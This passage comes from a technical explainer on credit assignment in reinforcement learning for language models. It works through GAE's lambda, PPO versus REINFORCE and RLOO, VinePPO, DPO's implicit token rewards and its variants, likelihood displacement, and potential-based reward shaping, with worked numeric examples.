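The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. The full formula also includes a discount factor, which is taken as 1 here. For example, suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before the four tokens in turn.

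| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.69 | +0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

With λ at 0, each token gets only its own error. The second token lowered the critic's prediction from 0.6 to 0.3, and it takes the blame. With λ at 1, the same token gets +0.40 because the response recovered and succeeded. The errors have all been added at full weight, so each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

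$$\hat A_t=R-\hat V(s_t)\qquad(\lambda=1)$$

With λ = 1 in generalized advantage estimation, a token's advantage is the reward for the whole response minus a baseline for the prefix. The advantages differ between tokens only because the baseline does. If the critic gave the same value to every prefix of the responses to a prompt, λ = 1 would give every token in a response the same advantage, exactly as broadcast credit does, while λ = 0 would give every token except the last an advantage of zero.

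Between these extremes, λ sets how far to trust the critic. Rearranging the sum shows which quantity GAE compares with the current prediction:

$$\hat A_t+\hat V(s_t)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{n-1}\hat V(s_{t+n})+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual reward. An error in V̂(s<sub>t</sub>) does not bias the policy update on average, because that prediction depends only on the prefix and acts as a baseline. Errors in the later predictions can bias it, because those prefixes contain the token being evaluated. If the critic overrates prefixes that contain the word "therefore", training with any λ below 1 will teach the policy to write "therefore".

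A low λ thus risks bias from a poor critic, while a high λ adds randomness from the tokens the policy wrote later. With a perfect critic, λ = 0 would be best for assigning credit because it gives the exact token advantage. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.36 for a token with 20 tokens after it and 0.006 for a token with 100 after it.

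### The 2024 case against the critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that this machinery did more harm than good in learning from human preferences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased.

Their explanation is that a pretrained language model has few plausible choices at each step, so noise in the updates is less of a problem than it is for the random policy that textbook reinforcement learning often starts with. In their Llama model, after the first token of the response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 together had more than 90%, from a vocabulary of 32,000. If the noise is already modest, reducing it further isn't worth the added bias.

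They then compared complete methods on those dialogues and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. GPT-4 judged 1,000 test responses against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and, in the last column, the average length of its responses.

| Method | Advantage | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B | Tokens (Llama) |
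|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | GAE with a critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| "Vanilla" policy gradient | Reward minus a learned prefix baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | Reward minus a moving average, broadcast | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | Leave-one-out, broadcast | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

The paper's best-known claim is that simple REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points. Its results show gaps of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, all for the method in the second row. That method is REINFORCE in a broad sense, but it still treats every token as an action and learns a baseline for each prefix. The comparison is therefore evidence against the way PPO uses a critic, but it does not settle whether the whole response should count as one action.

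The second and third rows bear on that question more directly. Treating the response as one action raised the win rate by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modeling partial responses is unnecessary. That is fair for these tasks, but the gains are too small to establish that modeling them does harm. With 1,000 comparisons per method, a difference of about 2 points could easily arise by chance. RLOO's larger lead over both comes partly from drawing four responses per prompt.

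The response lengths are another reason for caution. On the Llama dialogues, where PPO lost by the widest margin, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, about a third as long as REINFORCE's. A judge asked which answer is more helpful will often reject a one-line reply. PPO may have been failing in a specific way in those runs. A year later, research on longer responses found a fault in the usual setup that also makes responses too short.

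### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary PPO broke down when training models to do this. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy dropped on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The verifier checked only the answers and did not reward short responses, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

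Yuan and colleagues found two faults. The first is the common practice of initializing the critic with the reward model's weights. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it predicts low values at the start of a response and higher ones as the text grows, regardless of its content, so every token seems to improve the response. GAE adds up these false improvements, which gives the earliest tokens the most inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias toward early tokens for the shrinking responses.

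The second fault is that PPO normally computes the critic's training target with the same λ as the policy's advantages. With λ at 0.95, the final reward contributes almost nothing to the target for a prefix several hundred tokens before the end, so the critic mostly learns to match its own predictions for later prefixes.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the first fault by training the critic before the policy, on responses from a frozen model, until its predictions were accurate. They fixed the second by using λ = 1 for the critic, so that it learns directly from final rewards, and keeping λ = 0.95 for the policy. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0%. The policy still depends on the critic being right, because at λ = 0.95 its advantages include the critic's predictions for later prefixes. Yuan and colleagues write that any value function can be used in these advantages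 without adding bias, but their derivation only removes the prediction for the current prefix.

*VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, builds on this method and changes the policy's λ with the length of the response. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. At 0.95 that is 20 tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* makes it proportional to the length l:

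$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

If α were 0.05, for example, λ would be 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The estimate's effective horizon would always be about 5% of the response.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. It also beat DAPO, a refinement of GRPO without a critic, by more than 10 points on the same base model. This is good evidence that a critic can work on long reasoning, and it shows that the 2024 result about λ was partly due to bad critics. The evidence that token-level credit is better is weaker, because 10 points on AIME 2024 is only three of its 30 problems, and *VAPO* differs from DAPO in other ways. It adds an imitation loss on correct responses, which DAPO lacks, along with several changes borrowed from DAPO and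 GRPO.

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook lists not having to train a critic among GRPO's benefits, because research has not established best practices for learning a value function from a language model.

### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

A critic can score well on the usual measure and still assign credit poorly. *VinePPO*, first released in October 2024, tested this on critics from carefully tuned PPO runs. The paper estimated the true value of each prefix by having the policy complete it 256 times and averaging the rewards. It then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing.

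The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which is normally a sign of good training. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the policy solves half the problems about 90% of the time and the other half about 10% of the time, while individual steps move those chances up or down by 10 points. A critic whose values only distinguish easy problems from hard ones would have an explained variance of 0.94, but those values would not show which step to take.

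*VinePPO* replaces the critic with more sampling. It splits a response into steps, roughly at line breaks or sentence boundaries. At the start of each step, it samples nine continuations of the prefix from the policy and averages their rewards to estimate the prefix's value. The advantage of a step is the change in this average from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step receives that advantage. The policy does not train on the continuations.

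This worked better than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the resources it used on MATH and how much less training it needed to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | Seconds per training step, PPO | Seconds per training step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
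| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

*VinePPO* attributes its whole gain over PPO to better value estimates, on the grounds that everything else stayed the same, but the comparison also changes how much later randomness enters the credit. The tuned PPO used λ = 1, the best setting in the search, as in the 2024 experiments. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so its inability to rank next steps could add noise to the updates but could not bias them. *VinePPO* subtracts one sampled value from another, which corresponds to λ = 0 and excludes what happens after the step. Accurate values make this exclusion safe, so the result still favors finer credit, at least for solutions of up to 1,024 tokens.

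Longer responses would make the method require a lot of computation. For a solution with ten equal steps, nine continuations at each step boundary add up to about 40 times the length of the solution itself. The computation grows with both the number of steps and the length of the remaining text.

The paper gives worked examples of these advantages. In one problem about a parabola, the two steps that complete the square get +0.2 and +0.5, and the remaining algebra gets zero. In another, a step that solves for the wrong quantity gets −0.6. In a third, two routine and correct lines of adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, though the researchers remark that neither line is meaningfully wrong or insightful. These values may be partly noise, because with nine continuations per prefix and a success rate near one half, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. They may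 also reflect a real difference, if the policy is more error-prone after one way of writing the sum than after another.

### What resampled continuations can identify

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, examines when comparing an action with an alternative measures a causal effect. The first result covers an experiment that restores the same state twice, takes the actual action once and an alternative once, and lets the same policy finish under the same conditions. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that alternative.

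The effect is specific to those choices, and changing the alternative, continuation policy, length limit or verifier changes the quantity being measured. *VinePPO*, for example, compares a step with the steps the policy would usually take, and assumes that the current policy continues at a particular sampling temperature. Its estimates are the right ones for updating that policy, but they don't establish that a step was important in any broader sense. Another model trained on them as labels would be learning about the original policy's mistakes rather than its own.

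Restoring the state is also hard. Feeding the text of a prefix back into a model doesn't exactly recreate the original computation, including stored intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. Zhang cites evidence that this adds noise to token-level credit, and recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to measure how much they differ. This is a minor technical problem for a language model writing a solution on its own. It is more serious for an agent that uses tools, because the text may omit things that affect the outcome, such as the contents of a database or a file that an earlier command changed.

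The survey's second result shows how badly this can go wrong if one only has logs. Suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B, the choice depends on a hidden condition that the log doesn't record, and the task always succeeds. There are two possible explanations:

- A works under either condition, and B works only under the condition in which the agent chose it. Always using A would then be better, by 50 percentage points.
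- B works under either condition, and A works only under the condition in which the agent chose it. Always using B would then be better, by the same margin.

Both explanations produce identical logs, so no amount of logged data can determine even whether choosing A deserves positive or negative credit. This ambiguity requires a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the outcome. Ordinary text generation has no such factor, because the next token depends only on the prefix and a random draw. The problem matters for agents whose logs omit part of what they saw.

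Zhang classifies critics and models that score reasoning steps as predictive proxies unless someone has checked them against real continuations. The test with 256 completions was such a check, and those critics failed the part about choosing between steps.

### Where the KL penalty enters

The KL penalty can give tokens different credit even when a method has no critic. RLOO and PPO usually include the penalty in the reward, while GRPO usually includes it in the loss, but this choice is independent of the method. For example, the PPO runs in *VinePPO* include it in the loss.

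Suppose a three-token response has a reward of 1 and β = 0.1. The log-ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are 0.5, 2.0 and 0, so the second token is about seven times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives penalties of 0.05, 0.20 and 0. The table shows the weight on each token's gradient before subtracting any baseline.

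| Token | Log-ratio | Total subtracted from the reward (RLOO) | Subtracted token by token (PPO, λ = 1) | Separate term in the loss (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RLOO penalizes every token for the drift of the entire response. PPO penalizes each token for its own drift and any that comes later, so the first token receives the largest penalty. This makes sense if the first token led the policy into unusual text. The critic learns to predict rewards with these penalties subtracted, so its baseline removes the part of the later penalty that was predictable from the prefix.

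In the last column, the penalty on each token depends only on that token's own probabilities. GRPO's usual penalty for a token is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is the gradient of the token's log-probability multiplied by 1 − ρ, so the weight on the token falls by β(1 − ρ), which is 0.09 for the second token. The first token's weight is not reduced for leading to the second, so the average update differs from the one that including the penalty in the reward would give.

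The penalty in the loss also scales differently from the penalty in the reward. Since 1 − ρ can't exceed 1, the term in the loss lowers the weight of a token that has become a thousand times as likely by at most 0.1 in this example, whereas the penalty in the reward would lower it by 0.69. For tokens that have become less likely, the term in the loss has the larger effect. If the policy draws a token that it now considers seven times less likely than the reference model does, the term in the loss adds 0.6 to the token's weight, while the penalty in the reward would add about 0.2.

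Where the penalty is placed also matters when all the responses to a prompt are correct. If it is in the reward, RLOO still gives the responses different advantages and favors those closest to the reference model. Moving it to the loss makes all their advantages zero, so the update comes only from the penalty, which moves each token's probability back toward its value under the reference model.

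## DPO: a loss on whole responses that implies a reward for each token

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* by treating the whole response as a single action, which would make DPO a purely sequence-level method. A year later, two of them and new colleagues derived the same loss in the token-level MDP and argued that it assigns credit to individual tokens.

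### From rewards to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the usual goal of a high average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. If the policy could give every response any probability, this goal would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. The products are 0.80 and 0.54, so the best policy writes the second response about 40% of the time instead of 20%.

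Nobody can add up Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. DPO avoids it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example the log-ratios are −0.30 and +0.70. Both are 0.30 below the true rewards, but they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of the unknown best policy gives the DPO loss:

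$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The scaled log-ratio r̂(y) is the implicit reward of a response, so one network serves as both policy and reward model. In theory, DPO has the same goal as fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it, but the two methods can differ in accuracy in practice.

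### One weight for each pair

The direction of the DPO update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor in front depends on the whole pair. Every token of the preferred response gets this weight, and every token of the other response gets its negative, so DPO gives all the tokens in a response the same credit, much as REINFORCE does. The σ term is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2 in implied reward and rises to 0.88 when it trails by 2, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

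Tokens still get different implicit rewards, because equal weights don't produce equal changes in probability. If both responses start with the same words, the two updates to those words cancel exactly. After the responses diverge, the cancellation depends on the data and on how the network generalizes. Updates to a common word that appears equally often in preferred and dispreferred responses largely cancel, because all prefixes share the same parameters, whereas a factual error that appears mostly in dispreferred responses is consistently pushed down. The size of an update also depends on the token's current probability. The update to a token's own logit is only 0.01 of the weight when its probability is 0.99, but 0.9 of the weight when its probability is 0.1.

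The earlier argument that broadcast credit averages out assumed that responses are sampled from the current policy. DPO normally trains on a fixed dataset of pairs, so that argument doesn't apply. Whether the credit on a filler word cancels out depends on how often the word occurs in the preferred and rejected responses.

### The same loss, derived token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from a reward r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) for each token and look for the policy that maximizes total reward minus the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always pick the token with the highest expected future reward. With it, the best policy spreads its probability:

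$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Q* is a "soft" Q-function, and V* is a smoothed maximum of its values. For two tokens with Q* values of 1 and 0, V* is 1.31 when β is 1 and 1.001 when β is 0.2. Unlike the Q and V of the previous sections, Q* and V* describe the best policy instead of the current one, and they include the KL penalty.

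The first formula is a softmax, so the logits of any language model are the soft Q-function, up to scale, for some reward. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", refers to this result. This is little evidence that the model is good, because the reward may be a strange one.

The next step is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a token to the value of the prefix it leads to:

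$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

V* is zero after the end-of-text token. A response never returns to an earlier prefix, so one can work backward from the end and recover exactly one Q* from each reward, and one reward from each Q*. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives β log π* = Q* − V*. Substituting the Bellman equation into it gives

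$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Summing this over the response cancels the intermediate V* terms and leaves the total reward minus V*(x). Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so subtracting one response's sum from the other's cancels V*(x) too. V*(x) equals β log Z(x), and the result is the same DPO loss.

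The second derivation doesn't change training, but it gives each token's log-ratio a meaning. If the whole reward arrives at the end, then r is zero for every earlier token, and the log-ratio is the change in V* when the policy adds that token. This has the same form as the exact token advantage. If a policy reached the optimum, its log-ratios would therefore give the correct credit for each token, even though training gave all the tokens in each response equal weight.

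### What a preference leaves open

Real training uses a limited set of pairs, and each pair constrains only the difference between two sums of token rewards. In the earlier example, a response is "Sure" or "Well" followed by "right" or "wrong". Suppose the reference model gives each option a probability of 1/2, β is 1, and the data contains only one pair, in which "Sure, right" is preferred to "Well, wrong". The table shows the implicit token rewards of three policies.

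| Policy | "Sure" | "right" | "Well" | "wrong" | Difference between responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Sure" 90% of the time | +0.59 | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Writes "right" 90% of the time | 0 | +0.59 | 0 | −1.61 | 2.20 |
| Writes each 75% of the time | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 2.20 |

All three policies have a DPO loss of 0.105, so the loss is the same whether a policy credits the greeting or the answer. If "right" is equally likely after either greeting, gradient descent reaches the third policy, because equal weights move both choices by the same amount. That policy gives half the credit to the greeting.

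A second pair can distinguish the two policies. If "Sure, right" is also preferred to "Sure, wrong", the greeting's contribution cancels because both responses share it, so only the second token can explain the preference. The first policy doesn't fit this pair, while the second fits both pairs if the preference is as strong as before. Pairs that share most of their text are therefore more informative about tokens than pairs of unrelated responses.

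Another ambiguity would remain even with unlimited comparisons of every possible response. Those comparisons would determine the best policy and all its log-ratios, but not the token rewards behind them. One judge might award a point as soon as "Sure" appears, and another might award it at the end of any response that began with "Sure". The totals are identical, so both judges produce the same preferences. In general, adding Φ(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>t</sub>) to every token's reward, for any function Φ of the prefix that is zero at the end of a response, doesn't change the preferences or the best policy. This is harmless for training, but it means that an implicit reward is a convention for dividing up the total and can't be read as a person's judgment of a token.

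Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues accept much of this. They write that DPO always fits the optimal advantages for *some* reward, and that how close these are to the advantages under the true reward depends on the training data.

Models that people use may also be far from the optimum of the loss. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best settings for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model barely reduced the loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the usual DPO model won 41.7% of comparisons. Training until the loss converged lowered this to 30.7%, almost exactly the score before DPO. The theorem describes a perfectly trained policy, so it offers little assurance about the token rewards of a model whose training stopped early.

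### Do the token rewards find mistakes?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found evidence that DPO learns token-level credit by putting two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post. The post's writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, but the altered summary described a $250,000 offer for a management position. The researchers computed each token's implicit reward with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they had trained with DPO on summaries. The false salary and the false position stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the same rewards as before. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, which suggests that one mistake didn't distort the rewards of all the tokens that followed.

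Two more examples, in which the false details were a "busted knee" and an "iPhone", gave similar results. The paper describes this evidence as qualitative and recommends larger studies. The errors were also easier to find than a mistake in a line of algebra, because each contradicted the post outright and the edited summary kept most of the original wording.

The same paper reports a test of the theory using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the policy is optimal, searching for probable text also means searching for high reward, because the log-probability of a partial response already includes the value of what can follow. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, despite GPT-4's known bias toward longer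 text. In one sample, the five-beam summary copies a whole sentence from the post.

This is weaker evidence for token credit than it may seem, because beam search was a standard way to improve translations long before preference training. The same search on the reference model would be needed as a control. In the paper's appendix, a PPO-trained model showed a similar pattern: it improved with two beams but wrote longer, worse summaries with more. The decline is consistent with the search exploiting flaws in a learned reward, but it occurred in both models, so it isn't specific to DPO.

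Later work found less convincing token rewards. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a grade-school math problem where DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution. It gave little weight to the amounts of money, including the wrong figure, "$135". They say such failures occur because the reward depends on the model's own probabilities, which can be high for confident mistakes, and because the reference model adds outliers.

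The first reason is incomplete, because the log-ratio measures a change in probability. A token with probability 0.99 under both models gets a reward of about zero. The reference model also limits how high the reward can be. The maximum is about 0.05β for a token with reference probability 0.95 and about 1.2β for one with 0.3. In a worked solution, the next digit is often nearly certain, while the choice between a new line and another sentence is less predictable. An exact advantage is also near zero for a token that the policy almost always writes, so low rewards for correct numbers may be right, but the missing penalty for "$135" is a failure.

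*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares DPO with its own variant, DPO-BMC. In the example it shows, DPO-BMC gives more reward to an important phrase, "descending order", and penalizes wrong tokens more clearly. Yet the two models rank whole responses almost equally well, with 72.2% accuracy for DPO and 73.6% for DPO-BMC. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model divides credit within a response.

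The credit each token receives also changes during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, compared the tokens with the largest implicit rewards, positive or negative, early and late in a DPO run, and found that the two sets overlapped by 56%. They suggest that the misplaced rewards in the math example reflect an early stage of training. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens becomes steadily more like the ranking at the final checkpoint, but any run that converges would show this, even if it converges on the wrong tokens. They also found that implicit rewards fluctuate most at positions where the reference model is uncertain, which fits the line breaks better.

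Both sides offer only a few hand-picked examples. A stronger test would be to mark the wrong tokens in a large set of responses and count how often the lowest implicit rewards fall on them. The result would matter beyond DPO because some methods use these token rewards in PPO.

### Variants that add token-level terms

The label "token-level DPO" covers two different changes to the loss. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the KL term. They noticed that under DPO the policy drifts from the reference model faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, measures drift at every prefix of a response by comparing the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and adds up the results. The loss is

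$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u - \alpha\,\delta\big), \qquad \delta = \beta D(y_l) - \beta D(y_w)$$

where u is DPO's difference in implicit rewards, D(y) is the summed drift over the response y, and α sets the strength of the correction. In the better of two versions, training treats D(y<sub>w</sub>) as a constant, because the loss would otherwise encourage more drift on preferred responses. On Anthropic's dialogue data this version raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.3%, and raised entropy, a measure of variety, from 3.2 to 4.9. It also earned more reward for a given amount of drift when Zeng and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews.

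TDPO doesn't change u, so the tokens in a response still share one weight in that term. Its gains are evidence for controlling drift token by token, but they don't show that finer credit assignment helps.

TGDPO, from Zhu and colleagues, gives tokens different weights. It first trains an ordinary DPO model and takes that model's implicit reward for each token, r̂<sub>t</sub>. A second run multiplies each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂<sub>t</sub> in the preferred response and by 1 − αr̂<sub>t</sub> in the rejected response. With α at 0.5, a token with a reward of −0.4 gets a weight of 0.8 in the preferred response and 1.2 in the rejected one. Because the weight of 0.8 is still positive, the direct effect in a preferred response is to raise the token's probability, but by less than a weight of 1 would. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say that the policy will gradually lower the probability of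 such a token even there.

Unequal weights also stop the partition functions in the loss from cancelling. The weighted loss has one for every prefix, and the prefixes differ after the two responses diverge. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that they don't depend on the policy and can't change which of two policies fits a pair better. That holds for a single pair, but over a dataset the dropped terms would change how much each pair counts. Zhao and colleagues, whose method has the same problem, call their loss an approximation.

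The method, Se-DPO, recomputes the weights throughout training from the policy's current implicit rewards and the reference model's uncertainty. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Arena-Hard also measures win rates, while MT-Bench gives each answer an absolute score.

| Method | Source of token weights | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
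| Before preference training | – | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | All equal | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Fixed credit | The policy's own rewards after a short warm-up | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | Rewards from a finished DPO model | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | The policy's own rewards, updated continually | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Win rates rise from one method to the next, while the MT-Bench score falls from 8.2 to 6.9, below its level before preference training. Models trained with Se-DPO also give longer answers than those trained with DPO, though they keep a large lead when the benchmark corrects for length. These results therefore don't clearly show that the answers improved overall.

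It is even less clear that accurate credit explains the gains. Zhu and colleagues repeated TGDPO with token rewards from a much weaker DPO model, which won 34.8% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, compared with 41.7% for the usual one. The final results were nearly identical, at 42.8% and 43.9%. They present this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the method doesn't depend much on which tokens get the credit, and that the gains come from some other effect of the weights. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would help separate the two explanations. Work on such weights continues. *TIS-DPO* (2024) adds an importance weight for each token to TDPO, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) combines the whole-response loss with a risk score for each token.

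### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses it trains on. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, which can widen while both responses become less likely.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that a decline should be expected. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so the average is negative whenever the two differ. If the probabilities of two options move from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and their average under the old probabilities is −0.51. Developers commonly train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses before DPO begins. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model,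 so their average log-ratio should fall. In the paper's runs, it fell when the reference model had been trained this way and stayed above zero when it had not.

This leaves open where the lost probability goes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and studied it in a simple setting, training on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

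| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |

A shift to another spelling is harmless, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. This reversal tended to happen when the two tokens in the pair had similar meanings.

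The cause is how the network represents tokens. It computes a token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the prefix, and the token's output vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred one's. Suppose, for simplicity, that each output vector is a single number for negativity: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" over "Never" then moves the hidden value by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The logit of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.5.

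These answers have only one token, so credit for the response is the same as credit for the token. Broadcasting therefore can't be causing the displacement here, and dividing credit more finely within a response can't remove it.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors of the two responses, and found that it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this, and worked better than adding an imitation term for the preferred responses.

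## Rewards for parts of a response

PPO and GRPO usually use one reward at the end of a response. Another approach is to use dense rewards, which score individual tokens or steps within the response. Researchers often describe this as better credit assignment, but it can involve three different changes. A method can split the response's score among its tokens and keep the total the same. It can add information that the score didn't contain, such as a person's judgment that the third line of a proof is wrong. Or it can change the goal, for instance by judging a solution by its worst step instead of its final answer. Only the first change is purely credit assignment. When a method adds information or changes the goal, better results may come from that instead of from finer-grained credit assignment.

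### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

The standard way to add token rewards without changing the goal is potential-based shaping, the same adjustment that leaves preferences unchanged in DPO. Each token's reward gains the change in a function Φ of the prefix, called the potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding the change in a potential function Φ to the reward at each step never changes which policy is best. For text without discounting, the proof is short, because the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed. If Φ is zero at the end of a response, the total reward for response y to prompt x changes from R(x,y) to R(x,y) − Φ(x). Φ(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the differences between their total rewards stay the same.

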